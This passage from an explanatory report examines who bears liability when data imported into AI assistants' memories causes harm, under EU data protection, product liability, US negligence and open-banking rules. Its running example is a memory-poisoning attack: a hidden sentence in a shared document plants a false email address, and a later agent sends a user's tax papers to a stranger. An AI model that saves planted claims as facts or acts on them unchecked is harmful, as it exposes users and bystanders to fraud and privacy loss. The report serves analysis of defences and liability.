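A platform that wants to keep its users has an incentive to find applicants unsafe. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to offer transfers to other companies, but DTI notes that it gives no specific guidance on how strictly they may check the recipients. DTI concedes that an overly cautious review could bring back the behaviour the law is meant to end.

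The Data Transfer Initiative's (DTI's) main reply is in *Establishing trust in data portability* (2024), which says that companies should not treat its trust model as a litmus test or expect a perfect score. The model sets no pass mark because the right level of trust depends on the data and the circumstances. This flexibility protects small applicants from a rigid checklist, but it also lets a platform keep rejecting an applicant's answers as not good enough. The registry's fixed levels limit that discretion, because a platform that refuses a Level 2 company has to explain what DTI's reviewers missed.

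DTI also wants every refusal to explain the reasons and how the applicant can fix the problems, and it wants a person to review any appeal. Meta follows much of this by giving unsuccessful applicants its reasons and letting them try again, but applicants appeal a formal refusal through their contact at Meta.

Dusseault suggests that platforms could often filter the data instead of refusing the transfer. A company that considers photo transfers too dangerous could, by default, leave out photos that appear to show passports or medical records, and let users switch the filter off.

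If a platform still refuses, DTI says users should always be able to download their data and upload it wherever they like. The source service can't prevent this and may never know where the data went. That protects users from a platform's excuses, but it also means the owner of the imaginary photo service could bypass the registry by asking people to download their photos and upload them to him in return for the Robux.

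## Who pays when imported data causes harm

When imported data causes harm, each company that handled it can blame another. Zep's *The Private Agent Memory Fallacy* calls this an "unsolvable liability problem" for portable memory. The argument is worth checking because Zep sells memory software for AI agents and could lose some business to a memory "wallet" that users controlled. However, Zep could presumably also sell the software behind such a wallet.

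Zep expects the AI vendor to blame the memory platform for supplying bad data, and the platform to say it only passed the data along with the user's permission. Zep argues that the service where the poisoning happened couldn't have foreseen harm at a different company, and thinks that responsibility spread so thinly is "likely uninsurable". It cites a paper on attacks against agent memory for the security risk, but no court case or insurer for its legal claims.

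The companies would almost certainly blame one another, but that doesn't mean the excuses would work.

### One false memory and four companies

Suppose a woman in Belgium asks assistant A to summarise a shared document. A stranger has hidden a sentence in it that gives a false email address for her accountant, and A saves the address to memory. Some months later she exports her memories from A to B, a memory store she subscribes to, and switches to assistant C, which reads them from B. In April she asks C's agent to send her tax papers to her accountant, and the agent sends them to the stranger through D, an email tool.

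The stranger uses the papers to take out a loan in her name. Clearing this up costs her €4,000 in legal fees and lost work. The papers also contain her lodger's bank details.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could prove afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Service A | Whether to save a claim from a shared document as a fact | Where the address came from, if it still has the conversation |
| Store B | Who could read or change the entry | That the entry arrived from her export and stayed the same |
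| Service C | Whether to trust an imported address, and whether to ask her before using it | What the agent read, what it sent, and whether she approved |
| Tool D | Delivery, and perhaps a warning about a new recipient | The recipient, the time and the account that sent the email |
| The woman | What she exported and approved | What she saw on screen, if she kept a copy |

The stranger is most to blame but will probably never be found. Company C had the last good chance to prevent the harm, because it could have shown her the address and asked whether it was right. Company A had the best chance to notice that the address came from someone else's document.

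If the woman closed her account with A when she switched, A may have deleted the conversation by April, and C's only evidence would be an entry that looks like her own note. A signed record of where the entry came from would help, provided A had recorded the document as the source. Without that record, C can show that the false address came in with the import but not how it got into her memories.

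### What each company owes under EU data protection law

In the EU, her main claim would be under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679). A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, while a *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. A and C are both controllers, but the woman is not, as long as she uses the assistants for purely private purposes.

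Article 20 gives her the right to receive the data she provided to A and pass it to another controller. Under the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016, revised 2017), A is not responsible for what the recipient does with the data, because the woman chose the recipient. A also has no specific duty to check the quality of the data before sending it, but it must establish that the request really comes from her and protect the data in transit.

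This helps A less than it seems to, because the woman's complaint is that A saved a stranger's claim as a fact about her accountant long before the export. The guidelines note that the data should already be accurate under the GDPR's general rules.

The guidelines' reassurance may not cover this entry. It applies to companies answering requests under Article 20, which covers data the user provided, including records of their activity, but not what a company infers or derives from that data. A wrote this memory itself, from a document that somebody else wrote. If the entry counts as derived data, A exported it voluntarily and can't rely as easily on guidance about what Article 20 requires.

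B's claim to be a mere conduit is also incomplete. According to the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, a company that handles ported data on a person's behalf should count as a controller even if it only stores the data. B therefore has its own security duties, but it has probably met them if it kept the entry safe and unchanged. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that a store must check whether an accountant has moved.

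The company that receives the data has the weakest excuse when that data causes harm. It becomes a new controller, responsible for the data's accuracy, integrity and confidentiality. It doesn't have to accept imported data, and it should keep only what is relevant to its service. It can't simply blame the company that sent the bad data, because it decided to accept the data and let an agent act on it.

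D's liability depends on who hired it. If D sends emails for C under contract, it is probably C's processor, and Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that binds D to C's documented instructions. D is then liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against C's lawful instructions, and delivering the email to the address C supplied does neither. If D is the woman's own email provider, it is more likely to be a separate controller, but she would still have to show what it did wrong.

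Article 32 of the GDPR requires all four companies to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of protection. The risks they must consider include unlawful alteration and unauthorised disclosure. A court could reasonably treat a planted memory as an alteration and the email as an unauthorised disclosure. The defences that Pulipaka and colleagues tested would then be evidence of the state of the art, and a company that had never tried anything similar would have trouble arguing that its security was appropriate.

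### Proving the claim

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from an infringement of the regulation can claim compensation, including for non-financial harm. A company is not liable if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has interpreted controllers' liability strictly. Hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency in 2019, and data about millions of people ended up on the internet. Many of them sued because they feared misuse. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the court's press release on the judgment, a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that it was adequate. The agency couldn't escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack. Fear of misuse can also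 count as damage in itself.

The woman would benefit from all of this. C would have to justify its own security, which she can't inspect, and couldn't simply blame the stranger. Her lodger might also have a claim, even if nobody has misused the bank details yet, because a well-founded fear of misuse could be enough.

Compensation under the GDPR still requires an infringement. Suppose C had tested its defences, marked the import as outside text and asked the woman to confirm the address, and she clicked "Yes" because she thought her accountant had moved. C might then prove that its measures were appropriate. If A could do the same, the woman would have lost €4,000 and nobody would owe her anything. The possibility that an attack succeeds even when every company took reasonable care is a bigger problem than Zep's worry that careless companies will escape liability by blaming one another.

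If she was using C at work, her employer would normally be the controller and C its processor. Clients whose data leaked could claim from the employer, which would have to recover what it could from C under their contract.

### Whether A and C take part in the same processing

Under Article 82, if several wrongdoers were involved in the same processing and each is responsible for some of the damage, each is liable for all of it. The purpose, according to the regulation's recital 146 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is to ensure that people receive full and effective compensation.

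Suppose C told D to block emails to new recipients, D failed to do so, and a court values the woman's damage, including distress, at €5,000. C and D both took part in sending the email, so she could collect the full €5,000 from C. If the court finds D 20% responsible, C can claim €1,000 from D. If D has gone bankrupt, C bears that €1,000 loss instead of the woman.

It is less clear that the rule covers A and C. EU data protection law generally treats companies that process the same data one after another, each for its own purposes, as separate controllers. A saved the entry for its own service, months before C had any contact with the woman. One could still argue that the rule should cover them, because both handled the same false entry and C's agent would not have gone wrong without A's mistake.

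In the 2019 Fashion ID case, the Court of Justice took a similar approach to a clothing retailer that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The retailer shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same reasoning, A would probably not share responsibility for the processing in which C's agent sends an email. If A and C had designed a direct transfer together, they might be joint controllers of the transfer. Article 26 would then require them to agree how to divide their duties, and the woman could exercise her rights against either of them. Even then, A's shared responsibility would probably end when the data reached C.

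She could still sue A separately. She would have to show that A broke the GDPR by storing the false address and that this caused her loss. A would answer that C's failure to check the address was the real cause. National courts would decide, and might reach different conclusions. Her lawyer would probably advise her to start with C.

The portability guidelines also predate AI assistants with memory. The European Commission and the EU's data protection regulators are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act. In May 2026, a Commission spokesperson expected the final version by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). The joint guidelines could clarify what a sender may check before a direct transfer, but they are less likely to settle who compensates a user for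 an agent's mistake.

### Product liability and the AI Act

Liability under product liability law does not depend on whether a company took reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers damage that defective products cause to natural persons. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law, so the details will vary somewhat.

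Software is now clearly a product. Under recital 13, the developer of an AI system should count as its manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively hard to prove, they may presume it.

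The directive would also block some of the excuses Zep expects. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can owe the whole amount. A manufacturer owes no less when an attacker also contributed to the harm, and it can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to the injured person.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Legal fees from identity theft are a purely financial loss, and a leaked tax return is a loss of privacy. Neither is enough for a claim on its own. The woman in Belgium could argue that the planted address corrupted her data, but deleting a memory entry costs almost nothing.

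A user could have a strong claim if C lost the note about their nut allergy during an import and then suggested a recipe that put them in hospital, because the harm would be a physical injury. The directive could also help if a false memory led an agent to delete someone's family photos.

The directive leaves a gap for software like OpenClaw because it exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable, but someone who installed it at home from a public code repository may have no manufacturer to sue.

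Zep also predicts that the EU's AI Act would probably classify portable memory platforms as "high-risk" and that compliance costs would make the business unviable. This looks wrong as a general prediction. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or helping judges apply the law. Storing a person's preferences and passing them to a chatbot isn't a listed use, and a simple data store may not even be an AI system.

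Zep may have been thinking of profiling, since a memory store holds a detailed picture of a person. The Act's strict rule on profiling only removes an exemption for systems that already have a listed use. A lender that used imported memories to score loan applicants would have a high-risk system, and the store that supplied it might have to provide technical information, but that wouldn't make every memory store high-risk.

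Classifying the system as high-risk wouldn't determine who compensates the woman, either, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but doesn't create a general right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases like hers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The timetable for the high-risk duties has also been uncertain since the Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

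### Negligence and contract terms in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so an American in the same position would probably start with negligence. She would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her a kind of harm the law compensates.

Zep's point about foreseeability matters most here. Courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so it may not help A to say that it had no idea she would move to C or that C's agent would send emails. After the 2024 demonstrations on ChatGPT and Microsoft's findings about "Summarize with AI" buttons, an AI company would struggle to argue that a planted memory was unforeseeable. The stranger's crime wouldn't necessarily excuse A or C either, because reasonable care should guard against this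 kind of crime.

The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. Many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, with exceptions that vary by state. The Supreme Court also held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone is not enough for a damages claim in federal court. An American lodger who only feared misuse of his bank details could therefore lose a claim that a Belgian lodger might win.

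States also differ on how to divide a loss. In some, a defendant who is partly at fault can owe the full amount, while in others it owes only its own share. If a jury in a state that limits defendants to their own share assigned half the blame to the missing stranger, the user might never recover that half.

A user harmed by imported data has probably agreed to terms that limit what she can claim. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped the company's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, far less than the cost of a lawyer. Many services also require private arbitration and bar class actions. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, such as in cases of gross negligence.

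The customer's lodger never agreed to C's terms, so the liability cap in them wouldn't bind him. A person who appears only in someone else's files may therefore be freer to sue than the customer is.

The four companies may also have no contracts with one another that cover the loss. Without one, if C pays the user, it would have to sue A to recover the money, and A may be a competitor that never knew about the import. Such litigation can be slow. In September 2026, courts were still deciding which claims over the 2025 thefts from Salesforce customers could go ahead.

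State portability laws don't fill this gap so far. Utah's Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 with an effective date of 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users move their data and connect to other services. As enacted, it was aimed at social networks, not assistants like ChatGPT or Claude. Its main provisions cover access and interoperability, so it would do little to settle who must compensate a user after a bad transfer.

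### How open banking allocates losses

Zep compares portable memory to Plaid, a US company that connects people's bank accounts to other apps. It argues that AI companies have more to lose from sharing data than banks did, and that AI memory is harder to standardise. It doesn't discuss how banking law divides the losses, the part of the comparison relevant to liability.

*Open banking* lets a customer give an outside company access to a bank account, either to read its transactions or to start payments. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive of 2015 sets the rules. Suppose a man uses an app that can start payments from his account, and a thief exploits a flaw in it to take €900.

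1. The man tells his bank that he didn't authorise the payment.
2. The bank refunds the €900 by the end of the next business day. It can hold back only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities.
3. The bank asks the app company for the money. The company has to prove that, on its side, the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults.
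4. If the app company is responsible, it must compensate the bank immediately.
5. The app company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee for such claims, so a small company can pay for a large mistake.

The man doesn't have to find out who was at fault. He deals with the bank he already knows, and the two companies argue afterwards. He may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if he acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

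These rules apply to payments. Companies that only read account data must also carry insurance against liability for unauthorised or fraudulent access to that data, but there is no automatic refund when data leaks. A memory store is more like one of these companies than a payment app.

The refund rule also applies only to payments the customer didn't authorise, so the bank generally doesn't owe the man an automatic refund if a fraudster tricks him into sending the €900 himself. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that would require banks to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, provided the customers report the fraud to the police and tell the bank. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up could owe money to banks. The 2015 rules continue to apply until the new ones take effect.

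The United Kingdom already goes further. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so they don't have to work out which of them could have done more to prevent the scam.

The rules have been less settled in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an open banking rule in October 2024 but declined to set out how banks and data companies should divide losses. Older federal law limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. The bureau later decided to reconsider the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the rule in the meantime.

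### What would carry over to AI

The most useful idea to borrow is that one company pays first. For the woman in Belgium, the natural choice is C, because she is C's customer, C's agent sent the email, and C has the records of what the agent read and did. C could then try to recover the money from A, B or D, and each would have to show that its own part had worked properly.

This would also give C a strong reason to ask before using an imported address for the first time. But C can avoid the cost by refusing imports, which the GDPR allows. A large company could afford to pay for occasional mistakes, while a startup might not risk importing years of memories from a rival's users. The rule could therefore make switching harder for the people it is meant to protect.

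The other difficulties come from the kind of harm.

| | Unauthorised payment | Email sent because of a false memory |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | The amount on the statement | Unclear, and perhaps unknown for years |
| Can the company undo it? | Mostly, by returning the money | No, because the stranger has read the file |
| Did the customer authorise it? | Usually a yes-or-no question | She asked for the email, but not to that address |
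| Where did the fault begin? | Usually in one of two companies' records | Perhaps in a document that no company has kept |

Authorisation may be the hardest of these to settle. C could argue that the woman authorised the email because she told the agent to email her accountant. She would reply that the agent sent it to somebody else. Banking law took years to deal with deceived customers, and with an agent, the attacker can also deceive the software without deceiving the customer. It seems fairer to treat the email as unauthorised, unless the agent showed her the address and she approved it.

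A refund scheme could begin with losses that are easy to count. If an imported memory led an agent to pay the wrong person, C could return the money, as a bank would. It could also pay fixed costs, such as replacing identity documents, up to a limit. Claims for distress and loss of privacy would still go to court. The scheme would leave out some of the worst harm, but victims would get some money quickly, without having to trace the history of a memory entry.

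A scheme with limits would also be easier to insure. Zep offers no evidence that the risk is uninsurable, though it may be expensive to cover and hard to price. Open banking shows that insurers will cover companies in the middle when the law defines what they owe. Zep's pessimism has some support, since Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. But insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty AI tools in 2025.

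Insurers probably worry most about a single attack that affects many customers at once. If a popular web page plants the same false memory in a million accounts, the claims arrive together, including claims from people who have since moved to other services. Card fraud is easier to insure because most cases are small and unconnected.

Open banking also depends on a regulator that decides who may take part. AI has no such regulator, and approval by a voluntary registry like DTI's doesn't oblige a company to carry insurance or compensate anyone.

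### Proposals for sharing responsibility

The AI industry has begun to treat agent security as a shared responsibility, as in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Under the brief, developers should work on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers, which offer agents to users, should limit what agents can reach, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs to help investigate incidents. The brief also lists users and tool providers, which are the outside services that agents interact with.

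It covers security practice, not who should compensate a victim. Still, a court or regulator could use such a list to judge what each company should have done. In the example, C is the deployer, and a missing log or an agent with more access than it needed would count against C.

The same approach could be hard on users. An agent can do more damage when a user grants it more permissions, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but that doesn't mean the user should bear the loss. The woman let C send email because C offered a feature that needs it, and she had no way to test how C treats imported memories. In the same brief, the Forum doubts that approval requests always amount to real oversight, since some users click through them.

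Companies could also settle by contract who pays in some cases. If A and C connected their services directly, they could agree to keep records of each import for a set period, report bad entries to each other and divide any compensation in fixed shares, as the UK's banks do. That wouldn't work when users copy and paste their data, because A doesn't know that C exists.

Zep would rather have rules for memory within each service, such as automatic limits on how long an assistant keeps memories, clear summaries, and an easy way to delete whole categories. These rules are sensible whether or not anyone switches services, and a shorter retention period might have removed the false address before April. But they don't solve the liability problem that Zep describes. If the woman had stayed with A, its agent could still have sent her tax papers to the stranger. She would have had fewer companies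 to argue with, but she would still have had to prove her loss and deal with A's terms.

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, in *Data Portability Revisited* (2025), argue for the opposite of Zep's approach. They want people to gather their data in secure personal spaces they control, with AI applications running on top. One of them co-founded Prifina, which works on user-held data, so this side of the debate also has a commercial interest.

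Personal control could improve the evidence, because the woman would have her own record of what she imported and when, but it could also leave her with more of the blame. If she runs the store herself, there is no company B to keep it secure, and the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party holds users responsible for protecting data on their own systems. If she also runs an open-source agent on her own computer, there may be no company C either. A rule that the service whose agent acted must pay first could then apply only to her.
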